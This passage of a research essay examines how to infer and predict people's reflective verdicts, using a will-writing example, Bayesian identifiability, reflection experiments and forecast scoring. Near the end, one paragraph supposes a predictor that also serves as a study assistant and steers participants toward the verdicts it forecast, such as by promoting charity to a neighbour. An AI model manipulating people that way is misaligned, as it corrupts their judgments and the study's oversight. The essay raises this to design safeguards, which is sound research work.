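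Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of her skill, bias and confusion. Her behaviour $\pi$ is what the planner produces:

$$
p(R) = \pi.
$$

Even someone who knows $\pi$ perfectly learns nothing about $R$ from it, because every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. This is because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. If Ana leaves everything to her children, she may care most about them and reason well, or she may care most about strangers and reason so badly that she always does the opposite of what would help them.

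The second explanation seems absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help us reject it, for two reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together.

First, some useless explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Given a program for Ana's behaviour, a few more lines define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, along with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. On this account, Ana has never made a mistake. Second, any explanation has an opposite of nearly the same length. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

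$$
-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,
$$

and the explanation with Ana's preferences reversed fits her behaviour equally well. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which a favoured explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is considerably longer than the useless ones, but the argument from reversed preferences doesn't depend on this.

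This matters less for reflective verdicts than for preferences, because a verdict is a piece of behaviour. Any two explanations that fit everything Ana would do, including after the year, predict the same tick on the form. But the available records cover only her behaviour without the year. She might leave out charity because she has the tax rules wrong, in which case the briefing should change her answer, or because she cares only about her children, in which case it shouldn't. A predictor that estimates her preferences and then removes her mistakes has to distinguish these cases, and the records may not contain enough information to do so.

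### Assumptions that separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about which reward functions people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. They observe that people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

A small worked case appears in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their model allows for three kinds of departure from ideal choice. An agent may choose somewhat at random, taking action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}[a]}$, where $\mathrm{EU}$ is its expected utility and a larger $\alpha$ means less randomness. It may hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. And it may discount the future in a way that makes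 it inconsistent, multiplying the value of an outcome $d$ days away by

$$
\frac{1}{1 + kd}.
$$

With $k = 1$, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 dollars today, so a person prefers 100 dollars now. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the preference reverses, because 110 dollars after 31 days is worth 3.44 dollars today and 100 dollars after 30 days is worth 3.23.

In one test, an agent eats at a donut shop twice and once takes a longer route, avoiding the donut shops, to eat at a vegetarian café. Under a model without inconsistent discounting, the agent prefers donuts and the café visit is noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café and goes to the donut shop out of temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent also inferred a preference for the café. With a margin of 7 points either way, this is weak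 evidence that most people infer that preference.

The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because its list of possible planners is short. The list excludes agents that pursue the opposite of what they want and agents that ignore their utilities at every setting. Evans and colleagues chose this list and the uniform prior probabilities over its settings, and they acknowledge that such learning needs built-in assumptions. Treating the donuts as a lapse is also a normative judgment, since someone could hold that the agent simply likes donuts when they are close. Evans and colleagues checked the model against human opinion and said that finding another standard was a priority for further work.

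Another possibility is to look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. Different decision procedures can produce the same call, but they can reveal different motives. If hers estimates her chances from the cards, she wants the money. If it estimates from Bob's confident manner that she will probably lose, and she calls anyway, she wants to flatter him. This method works only if one knows what the parts of the procedure refer to, which is hard to determine for a human brain.

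A third route is to observe reflection. If Ana gets the tax briefing and changes her answer, researchers can record the new answer without a theory of her biases. This still requires a normative assumption, because someone has to decide what the briefing should contain, but that assumption is now part of the procedure, where everyone can read it.

### When evidence cannot change the odds

A predictor that uses Bayesian inference will produce a probability even for an unidentified quantity. Suppose it considers two models of how people's verdicts change with reflection, A and B, and starts with odds of 3:1 in favour of A. For data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

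$$
\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}.
$$

Suppose A and B make identical predictions for all reflection lasting up to one day, and differ only at ten years, when A gives a 0.9 chance of yes and B gives 0.3. If $D$ contains only reflection of up to one day, both models give it the same probability, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 3:1. This is true for ten participants and for ten million. The forecast for ten years is

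$$
0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75,
$$

and it never moves. Another predictor that started with odds of 1:3 would forecast 0.45 from the same data, and the two would go on disagreeing indefinitely. Someone watching the first predictor might take its steady 0.75 as a sign that it had learned the answer, although the figure comes entirely from its starting assumptions about A and B.

The prior also matters when a quantity is partially identified, because the data only narrow it to a range. In the trial with one answer per person, a Bayesian predictor would learn that the share of people moved from no to yes lies between 20 and 60 per cent, but whether it favoured 25 or 55 per cent would depend on its prior.

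The remedy is to find data on which the models disagree. Suppose they also differed slightly at one week, with A giving a 0.6 chance of yes and B giving 0.5. If 14 of 20 people said yes after a week, the last fraction would be

$$
\frac{0.6^{14} \times 0.4^{6}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 3.4,
$$

and the odds would rise from 3:1 to about 10:1. Twenty people who reflect for a week would then be worth more than millions who reflect for a day. The connection between the week and the decade comes from the models, though, and a third model might match A at one week and B at ten years.

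### What the Scientist AI accuracy claims cover

The accuracy argument for Scientist AI depends on the same distinction. Bengio and colleagues call a statement observable if there is some chance the data will directly record it, or if its truth could in principle be deduced from what the data could record. Ana's reflective verdict fails the first test once it is certain she won't have the year. It could pass the second only if other facts completely settled her answer, which seems unlikely.

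They make different claims for the two kinds of statement:

| | Proposition 4.16 | Claim 4.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Observable ones whose truth is deducible from the observed data | Uncertain ones, including unobservable ones |
| What the predictor decides | Whether the statement is true, false or unknown | Whether the statement's posterior probability lies in a given range |
| Standard of comparison | The posterior in the limit of unlimited data | The posterior given the data already collected |
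| What has to increase | Data and computation | Computation |
| Support | A proof from the paper's requirements | An informal argument that assumes convergence to the posterior |

For a deducible statement, the limiting posterior is 0 or 1. If the prior gives some weight to a correct model of the world, which the paper's assumptions are meant to ensure, that value is also correct, so approaching the limiting posterior means approaching the truth.

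Claim 4.18 concerns only the posterior. It can cover Ana's unobservable verdict because the data, the prior and the rules of probability determine whether the posterior for a yes is above 0.6. If the predictor's output is within $\delta$ of the posterior, an output between $\ell + \delta$ and $h - \delta$ guarantees that the posterior lies between $\ell$ and $h$. With $\ell = 0.6$, $h = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.03$, an output of 0.70 is enough for this guarantee, but an output of 0.62 is not, because the posterior could be 0.59.

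Since the posterior can itself be wrong about Ana, a predictor's error has two parts:

$$
|\text{output} - \text{truth}| \ \le\ |\text{output} - \text{posterior}| + |\text{posterior} - \text{truth}|.
$$

Suppose model B is correct, so the true chance of yes at ten years is 0.3. The posterior is 0.75, and a predictor with limited computation outputs 0.74. More computation can remove the 0.01 error in approximating the posterior, but neither more computation nor more data on reflection of up to one day can reduce the 0.45 gap between the posterior and the true chance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or the set of models is wrong.

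Their requirement that the data be informative doesn't solve the problem either. In the limit, the data must reveal as much about the causal model as the observable variables could, but that still can't distinguish two models that agree on all the observables. They give a harmless example of two such models, one in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds and the other the reverse. They also require future events to share causal mechanisms with past ones, on the grounds that causal laws don't change over time. This would help if the data showed the relevant mechanism over the relevant range. A single unchanging law could relate how long someone reflects to the verdict they reach, but data that stop at one day of reflection would show only the beginning of the curve.

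### Dawid's objection

If no data could ever change the odds between two claims, there may be no reason to keep either. The statistician Philip Dawid made a similar objection in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), arguing that conclusions may depend on assumptions nobody can check about how a person's two potential outcomes are related. To estimate what an action is likely to do, a statistician needs only the distribution of results under each option. In the 40/60 trial, Dawid would use the two percentages and their difference, but not the share of people moved from no to yes. He accepted that counterfactuals are relevant to asking what caused an effect that has already occurred, but warned that the answers may remain ambiguous even with perfect statistics.

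One reply to the charge that the disputed quantities are empty comes from Bareinboim and colleagues, who hold that anyone who grants that causal mechanisms generate the data has already granted that counterfactual questions have answers, whether or not anybody can learn them. A sceptic can refuse to grant the mechanisms, or can say that an answer nobody can learn is of no use. The bounds are a better reply to this sceptic, because the trial shows that it would be false to claim that reflection moved 10 per cent of people from no to yes.

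Pearl has also replied that counterfactuals can imply ordinary predictions. "The headache would have gone if you had taken aspirin" gives reason to expect that aspirin will work next time, if the conditions behind the headache persist. And people need answers about the past that comparing two percentages doesn't give. When a patient has died after a treatment, a court may want to know whether she would have lived without it.

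Dawid's objection has little force against the forecast for Ana if she has not yet signed. On 31 October 2026, somebody could still test "if Ana gets the year, she will tick yes" by giving her the year and checking her answer. By 2 November, when she has signed and gone back to work, the same forecast is about a year that will not happen. Nothing about her has changed except that the opportunity has passed, and it would be odd to discard a probability that was reasonable two days earlier. The objection is much stronger against a forecast of what Railton's fully informed adviser would want for Ana, because nobody could ever have arranged such a test.

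## Observing people before and after real reflection

Ana will never get her year of reflection, but researchers have asked other people a question, given them time, arguments or people to talk to, and then asked again. The second answers are only partial observations, because the reflection lasted a weekend in some experiments and less than a minute in others. Collecting two answers from the same person is easier than showing that reflection explains the difference between them, since people also misread questions, get bored and try to please whoever is asking.

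### Arguments about a gamble

Some of the oldest experiments concern a pair of imaginary lotteries with 100 numbered tickets, based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
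| Second choice: D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. The statistician Leonard Savage held that tickets paying the same under both options should not affect a choice, a rule he called the sure-thing principle. If we ignore tickets 12 to 100, the two choices are identical, so someone who takes A should also take C. When Allais put choices of this kind to him in 1952, Savage broke his principle. He then thought it over and changed his answer, concluding that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

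Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. They had 29 people choose, read an argument for the answer they had rejected, and choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. The sample was small, the money was imaginary, and no comparison group chose again without reading an argument.

The result also held in a study of 147 people with real money at stake. At first, 60 of them broke the principle and 87 followed it. After reading the case for the principle, 32 of the 60 followed it, and after reading Allais's case against it, 33 of the 87 broke it. So 65 people switched, but the number breaking the principle only went from 60 to 61. Someone who assumed that reflection changes nothing would have forecast that total to within one person but been wrong about 44 per cent of the individuals.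 Again, nobody chose a second time without reading an argument, so careless answers may account for some of the 65 switches.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed people both arguments before they chose. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the results puzzling because people rated the argument against the principle as more compelling, yet most followed the principle in the Allais problem. A researcher who recorded only which argument Ana found stronger might therefore get her verdict wrong.

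### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Another approach is to ask people which principles they accept before they make any choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, using six rules from decision theory. One was transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Participants could have a choice made according to a rule or make it themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. They then chose among lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

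The comparison was between rules instead of groups of people. For each rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck included its opposite, such as a rule that picks C over A in the example above. About 85 per cent of participants accepted a typical standard rule, and about 10 per cent accepted a typical opposite. When choices and rules conflicted, this is what happened:

| Response to the conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
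|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or changed the choices and still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

The two columns look quite different, which is good evidence that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. If participants had just been obeying whatever rule was on the screen, the columns would look alike.

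The evidence is weaker for individual rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck also recruited 500 people online to test independence, a rule closely related to Savage's principle. When these participants broke the rule, they changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts, the same rate as for its opposite. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people. People generally wanted to follow the rules, but saw their violations as mistakes for only two of the six: transitivity and a rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the harder rules even when someone points them out.

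An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The person may have considered the matter and stood by her choice, or she may not have understood the conflict, or she may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where participants paid a dollar to reject a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65 per cent at the last. Researchers studying wills should check that people can explain the briefing in their own words before counting their unchanged answers as considered.

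Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices about investing for retirement, without first asking them to commit to a principle. The study presented mathematically the same choice in several ways. Students who had answered differently saw both answers on one screen and said whether it made sense for the answers to differ. They could then change one answer, change both or leave them alone. To measure how readily people revise any answer when invited to, the researchers also included pairs of answers that already agreed. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent pairs led to a revision, compared with 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones.

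By the end of the second session, these students' inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and their violations of transitivity had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of those possible. Part of the first session's improvement had worn off by the time the students returned, so a study that stopped after one session would have overstated how settled the new answers were.

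The low revision rate for consistent pairs shows that an invitation to revise isn't enough to make people revise. It does not fully rule out a wish to please, because two conflicting answers side by side may look like an error that the researchers want corrected. However, students went on violating one principle as often as before, namely that a choice should be the same whether or not people see what could have happened earlier but didn't. If students were only trying to please the researchers, they should have revised their choices to fit this principle too.

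The revisions also moved towards riskier investments on average. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers and found no clear change in average risk aversion, but the variance of random error fell by about 70 per cent. On their account, most students had been fairly tolerant of risk all along, and reflection removed errors that had made them look cautious. They warn that this conclusion depends on the model being right. If a study found that people leave more to charity after a weekend of thought, it would likewise be unclear whether their preferences had changed or they had made fewer errors.

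### Order and framing in moral judgment

A *framing effect* occurs when wording alone changes people's answers. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme saves 200 of them for certain. About 72 per cent of respondents preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Only 22 per cent preferred it when the description said that 400 people would die, although the outcomes were the same. An *order effect* occurs when an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. People tend to judge diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one more harshly if they have just considered pushing a man in front of it to save the five.

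Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave both kinds of problem to professional philosophers and to a comparison group of other academics. They randomized wording and order, and had some participants pause to consider other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. The philosophers showed framing and order effects at least as large as the other academics did, and the pause didn't reduce these effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues were no less affected.

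Because the researchers compared groups, their results don't show what share of individuals changed their minds. *On Second Thought*, by Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, has the same limitation. Its five studies, with more than 1,800 people in total, compared people who answered in the usual way with people prompted to reflect carefully. The two groups gave much the same judgments about philosophical cases.

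These prompts are short, and a brief pause is a poor substitute for a year of free Fridays, but they are still evidence that time without new material may accomplish little. Similarly, in a 2023 experiment in the *Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology*, opposing arguments could shift moral judgments, but delay alone did not. If that holds for wills, the briefing and the meetings with the solicitor matter more to Ana's verdict than the number of free Fridays.

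The order in which people read the material can also affect their answers. Suppose 70 per cent of people say yes when they read the charities' records before their own family's finances, and 50 per cent say yes when they read them in the other order. A forecast of 0.6 would be about right for people given a random order, but too low for people who all read the charities' records first and too high for people who all read them second. Researchers should randomize the order and record which one each person received, so that forecasters can make predictions for a random order or a specific one.

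### America in One Room

The longest periods of reflection in these experiments have mostly taken place in groups. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, in which a representative sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, and spends a weekend discussing the issues in small moderated groups and questioning experts from competing sides. The participants then answer the questionnaire again in private. They don't have to agree or vote, so the second questionnaire still records each person's own view.

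*America in One Room* was a poll of this kind. In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States met in Texas to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A separate group stayed at home and answered the same questions before and after the event. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less. In one of the largest changes, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave before applying to return legally fell from nearly 80 per cent to about 40.

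A fall of that size means at least 40 in every 100 Republican participants gave up their support, and more did if others moved the opposite way. Without the group that stayed at home as a comparison, that week's news could also explain part of the change. But the comparison can't show which part of the weekend mattered, because the participants had briefings, experts, strangers to talk to and a trip to Texas, and the group at home had none of these.

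In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues returned to both groups about a year later and found significant differences in how people intended to vote and did vote. They attribute this to greater political engagement among those who had deliberated, but someone can stay engaged and still drift back to her old view on immigration. A validator needs to ask each person the original question again a year later to see whether the change in view lasted.

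Group discussion also reduces the amount of independent evidence. If one persuasive person wins over her whole group, a dozen changed answers come from a single event. For groups of $m$ people whose answers have correlation $\rho$ within a group, $n$ participants are worth about

$$
\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}
$$

independent ones. With 500 people in groups of 13 and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 310 people. Ana will mostly think alone or with her family, so a verdict that depends on the luck of the group is also an imperfect stand-in for hers.

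### Second thoughts about AI answers

People who rate a chatbot's answer usually do so before they have used it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that collects a second rating later. When a conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as shopping or homework, the extension prompts the user for an immediate rating. If an email that resembles the conversation arrives later, the extension shows the conversation again and prompts the user to say whether they would now rate it differently.

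Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71, falling in 32. Relevance ratings changed in 54, falling in 36. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy before a colleague told her the policy had been repealed. Another found a recipe confusing and got less food from it than expected, although that conversation wasn't rated.

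These are useful examples of reflection that includes consequences, which most laboratory studies leave out, but they are weak as measurements. The study had no comparison group that rated answers twice without a prompt to reconsider, and asking people whether they would rate an answer differently invites a change. The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, but the researchers tested five kinds of rating, and a standard correction for that would require a value below 0.01. The 71 pairs came from only eight people, and 111 conversations received no second rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory.

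Simulating the consequences of a choice is quicker than waiting for them. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues show people plausible simulated consequences of an AI's advice before asking for their ratings. These ratings may well be better than first impressions, but they cannot replace an observed verdict here, because the consequences come from a model. If Ana's predictor also simulated what would happen to her children under each will, her answer would partly reflect the predictor's own assumptions.

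### Separating reflection from noise and from the first answer

A study of wills can borrow from all of these designs. Most importantly, it would randomly assign participants either to reflect or to go about their lives as usual for the same length of time. All of them should get the same question at the end, in the same words and setting.

Giving a verdict before reflecting may affect the answer a person gives afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. They conclude that asking for a preference influences how it forms. People may also repeat an answer to look consistent.

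Researchers can measure this by randomizing who is asked first as well as who reflects. Suppose four groups give these shares of yes at the end:

| | Weekend of reflection | Ordinary weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a starting verdict | 60% | 40% |
| Gave no starting verdict | 68% | 40% |

Reflection raises the share by 20 points among people who gave a starting verdict and by 28 among those who did not, so giving a first answer seems to have kept some people from changing their minds. Which figure to use depends on the forecast. The upper row is the better match for Ana because her forecast uses her starting verdict. A forecast for someone who has never considered the question should be compared with the lower row.

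Repeating the question without reflection measures ordinary noise. Suppose that on each occasion people tick a box they don't mean with probability $e = 0.1$. Two answers from someone whose view never changes will then disagree with probability

$$
s = 2e(1-e) = 0.18.
$$

So 18 per cent of people would seem to change their minds over an ordinary weekend. If the figure after a weekend of reflection is 30 per cent, it is tempting to subtract and conclude that 12 per cent really changed. But a slip can also hide a real change by making the two answers match. If a share $r$ really changed, the observed share is

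$$
r(1-s) + (1-r)s,
$$

and setting this equal to 0.30 gives $r \approx 0.19$.

Even this assumes that people slip as often after reflecting as before. The drop in random error that Benjamin and colleagues estimated suggests they may slip less. If the error rate fell from 0.10 to 0.03 with reflection, $s$ for the reflecting group would be about 0.12, and the same 30 per cent would imply that 23 per cent of people really changed. Researchers could estimate the later error rate by asking the question again a few days after reflection ends, with no new material in between. They should vary the layout and mix in other questions so that people don't just repeat the answers they remember.

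Asking people for their view only at the end of the weekend also reveals little about how they reached it. Asking after a day, a week and a month shows whether their answers are still changing, but each round gives them another chance to commit to an answer. It therefore makes sense to randomly assign some people to answer every time and others only at the end. If the two groups' final answers agree, the interim questions probably did little harm.

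People's reasons help researchers interpret why their answers changed. One person may switch to yes because she misunderstood inheritance tax, and another may change her mind because she met a hospice nurse. A predictor may be able to foresee the first change more easily. Benjamin and colleagues let some students explain their revisions in their own words and gave others a list of reasons to choose from. Free text can reveal causes that nobody anticipated, but answers from a list are easier to count. In the work they review, writing down reasons before choosing sometimes reduced framing effects but made performance worse in other tasks, so researchers should ask for reasons only after the verdict unless the procedure itself includes writing them down.

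### Who takes part and who steers

Random assignment makes the groups in a study comparable with each other, but not with Ana. People who volunteer for a weekend about inheritance may be retired, unusually generous or already undecided. The studies above relied heavily on students, and the BITE participants were frequent users of chatbots. Researchers can ask people who decline to take part for a starting verdict and a few facts about themselves. Large differences from the volunteers would be a warning, although similar starting verdicts wouldn't prove that the two groups would respond to reflection in the same way. Paying for childcare and lost wages would probably reduce selection bias more than any statistical adjustment.

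Dropout causes the same problem later. Of the students whom Benjamin and colleagues invited back, 86 per cent returned, which is a good rate. If a study of wills had the same return rate and 60 per cent of those who returned said yes, the figure for everyone invited back could be anywhere from 52 to 66 per cent, depending on what the missing 14 per cent would have said.

Organizers can steer a result without intending to, through the choice of speakers, the order of the agenda or a moderator's tone. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the main ways of testing people's attachment to principles of choice as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". In their first experiment, for example, Slovic and Tversky showed people only the case against their own first answer. The effect of showing only one side may be smaller than it looks, since people in one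 later test switched about as often after reading one argument as after reading both.

To check directly how much the organizers' choices affect the results, two teams with opposing views can each write a full briefing, with participants randomly assigned to read one. If 65 per cent of people say yes after one briefing and 62 per cent after the other, the organizers' choices probably made little difference. If the figures are 75 and 40 per cent, the study has mostly measured the effect of the briefings. It would also help to include questions on which reflection should have no effect, much as the pairs of consistent answers helped Benjamin and colleagues.

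An AI assistant that answers participants' questions raises the same concern on a larger scale, because one system can talk to everyone in the study. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems help shape what people come to want, so an assistant shouldn't count as a neutral source of facts. Researchers can randomly assign participants to one of several assistants or a human librarian, keep the transcripts, and compare the final verdicts.

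The worst arrangement would be to let the predictor under test also serve as the assistant, because it could influence the answers it predicted. It could forecast that Ana's neighbour will say yes, then make that answer more likely by spending a month telling him about malaria nets. This could happen unintentionally, since a model that overestimates the appeal of charity may also present charity more appealingly. Researchers should therefore seal the forecasts before reflection begins and use a different model, with no access to them, as the assistant.

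## Scoring a model against the reflection that was observed

After the participants finish reflecting, researchers can open the sealed forecasts and count how many were right. A model can score well without predicting any effect of reflection, because people often end a weekend of reflection with the answer they started with. So before anyone sees the final answers, the researchers have to decide what information the model may use and which simpler forecasts it has to beat.

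### Holding out people and questions

Researchers who test a model on Ana's neighbour must not train it on the neighbour's final verdict. What else to withhold depends on how people will use the model. If it will make forecasts for new people on a question that others have already reflected on, researchers can train it on 900 participants and test it on another 100. If nobody in the study answered Ana's question, researchers also have to hold out whole questions and their close variants. A model trained on data about who wants to leave a third of an estate to charity can already predict much about who would leave half. Researchers should keep people who deliberated in the same group together in either the training set or the test set, since they may have influenced one another.

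When the researchers seal the forecasts, they should also record the model's version, the prompt and all the information the model had about each person. Otherwise they may be tempted to try ten prompts and report only the one that did best. A language model's training data may also include the results. The safest test therefore uses answers collected after the model's training ended, though later models may train on those answers once researchers publish them.

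### Scores and baselines

Suppose 100 people reflect and 70 of them keep their starting verdict. Forecasting "no change" for everyone then scores 70 per cent. Here are two models that both score 78:

| Forecaster | Right about the 70 who kept their verdict | Right about the 30 who changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Cautious model | 70 | 8 | 78% |
| Bold model | 54 | 24 | 78% |

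The cautious model misses 22 of the 30 changes. The bold model finds 24 of them but also predicts 16 changes that don't happen. The evidence of beating "no change" is stronger for the cautious model. It disagrees with "no change" about 8 people and is right about all 8, which coin flips would match less than 1 per cent of the time. The bold model disagrees about 40 people and is right about 24, and coin flips would do at least that well about 13 per cent of the time.

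When changes are rare, a model can miss nearly all of them and still have high accuracy. If 95 of 100 people keep their verdict, a model that finds one of the five changes and raises no false alarms is 96 per cent accurate.

Percentages of correct answers also don't measure how confident the model was, so it is better to ask for probabilities and use a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If 30% of people change their verdict, a "no change" baseline that gives everyone a zero chance of changing has a Brier score of 0.30. Giving everyone a 0.3 chance improves the score to 0.21, though it uses no more information about any individual. A model should have to beat this second baseline, with the rate estimated from the training participants. The rate can also vary with the starting verdict, since people who start at "no" may switch more often than people who start at "yes".

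*Change My View?* (2026) uses language models to forecast whether the author of an online post will change their opinion. It reports this kind of comparison as a Brier skill score, the proportion by which a model reduces the error of a base-rate forecast. The models answer on a scale from 1 to 10, which the study converts to probabilities from 0 to 1. An answer of 10 therefore becomes a probability of 1, which gets the worst possible score if the author's opinion stays the same.

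Other baselines are worth adding if they are easy to compute. They include the most common final answer, the average for people of the same age and income, and a simple regression on the starting verdict and a few facts. If a large language model can't beat the regression, there is little reason to think it has learned anything special about reflection.

### The noise ceiling

No model will score 100 per cent, because people don't answer the same question identically every time. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach given that inconsistency. If it is 85 per cent, there are only 15 points to gain over "no change", and a model at 78 per cent has captured 8 of them. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls this share a model's completeness, and *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) writes it in terms of errors:

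$$
\frac{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{model}}}{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{best}}} = \frac{0.30 - 0.22}{0.30 - 0.15} \approx 0.53.
$$

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by counting how many people give the same answer when asked again, in this case soon after the reflection ends. The true ceiling can be higher than this repeat rate. If everyone has a settled view but ticks the wrong box 8 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent will repeat their answer. A forecaster who knew everyone's settled view would be right 92 per cent of the time, because a forecast is checked against one answer that might contain a slip, rather than two. On these figures the model has captured 8 of 22 points, rather than 8 of 15.

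Luck during the reflection, by contrast, may lower the best score anyone could achieve in advance to below 92 per cent, and perhaps below 85. A forecaster who writes before Ana's year begins can't know whom she will meet on the train, and asking her twice at the end can't show whether a second year would have ended differently. It makes sense to publish the raw scores next to any share of the attainable points, so that readers can try other ceilings.

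The repeated question is more informative for Brier scores. If someone says yes with probability $q$ each time, two independent answers differ with probability $2q(1-q)$. A forecaster who knows $q$ exactly still has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is half that probability. So if 15 per cent of people give a different answer the second time, no forecaster can expect an average Brier score below 0.075. This calculation also leaves out luck during the reflection, and it fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it.

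### Calibration and the people who changed

Suppose a model gives 1,000 people these chances of changing their verdict:

| Forecast chance of change | People | Number who changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 130 |

The forecasts match the frequencies in every row, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the base rate. If 0.075 is the lowest possible score, the model has achieved about 35 per cent of the possible improvement over the base rate.

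We can't judge whether the model can predict changes by looking only at the 300 people who changed, because that selects people by outcome. On average, the model gave them a 0.46 chance of changing, and all of them did, so it seems to have badly underestimated change even though we already know that it is calibrated. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that when outcomes are noisy, this kind of selection is bound to discredit even the most skilful forecasts. Selecting by outcome would also reward a model that gave everyone a 0.9 chance of changing. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the value predicted, as the table does, and then averaging the outcomes in each group.

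The model gave the 700 people who kept their verdict an average 0.23 chance of changing it, half the average it gave those who did change, so it can partly tell the two groups apart. A forecaster using only the base rate would give both groups 0.30. Researchers can also check calibration separately in any group they could have defined beforehand, such as people whose first verdict was yes.

### Predicting slower judgments in 2018

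*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to predict the results of longer thought. Because a single slow judgment can take hours to collect, the researchers wanted to use many quick judgments to predict a smaller number of slow ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks.

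In one task, people estimated how likely it was that, for example, a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise and another 180 to revise again. In the other task, political fact-checking, people judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search online. The three periods for this task lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

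The algorithms had to predict the probability a particular person would give at the end, whether or not that person was right. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, his slides on the pilot study, Evans explains that the eventual interest is in judgments that depend on preferences, which aren't objectively true or false.

These were some of the mean squared errors:

| Method | Estimation | Estimation, 97% of slow judgments hidden in training | Fact-checking |
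|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| Know the truth, assume people are certain of it | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Know the truth, predict people's average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 |

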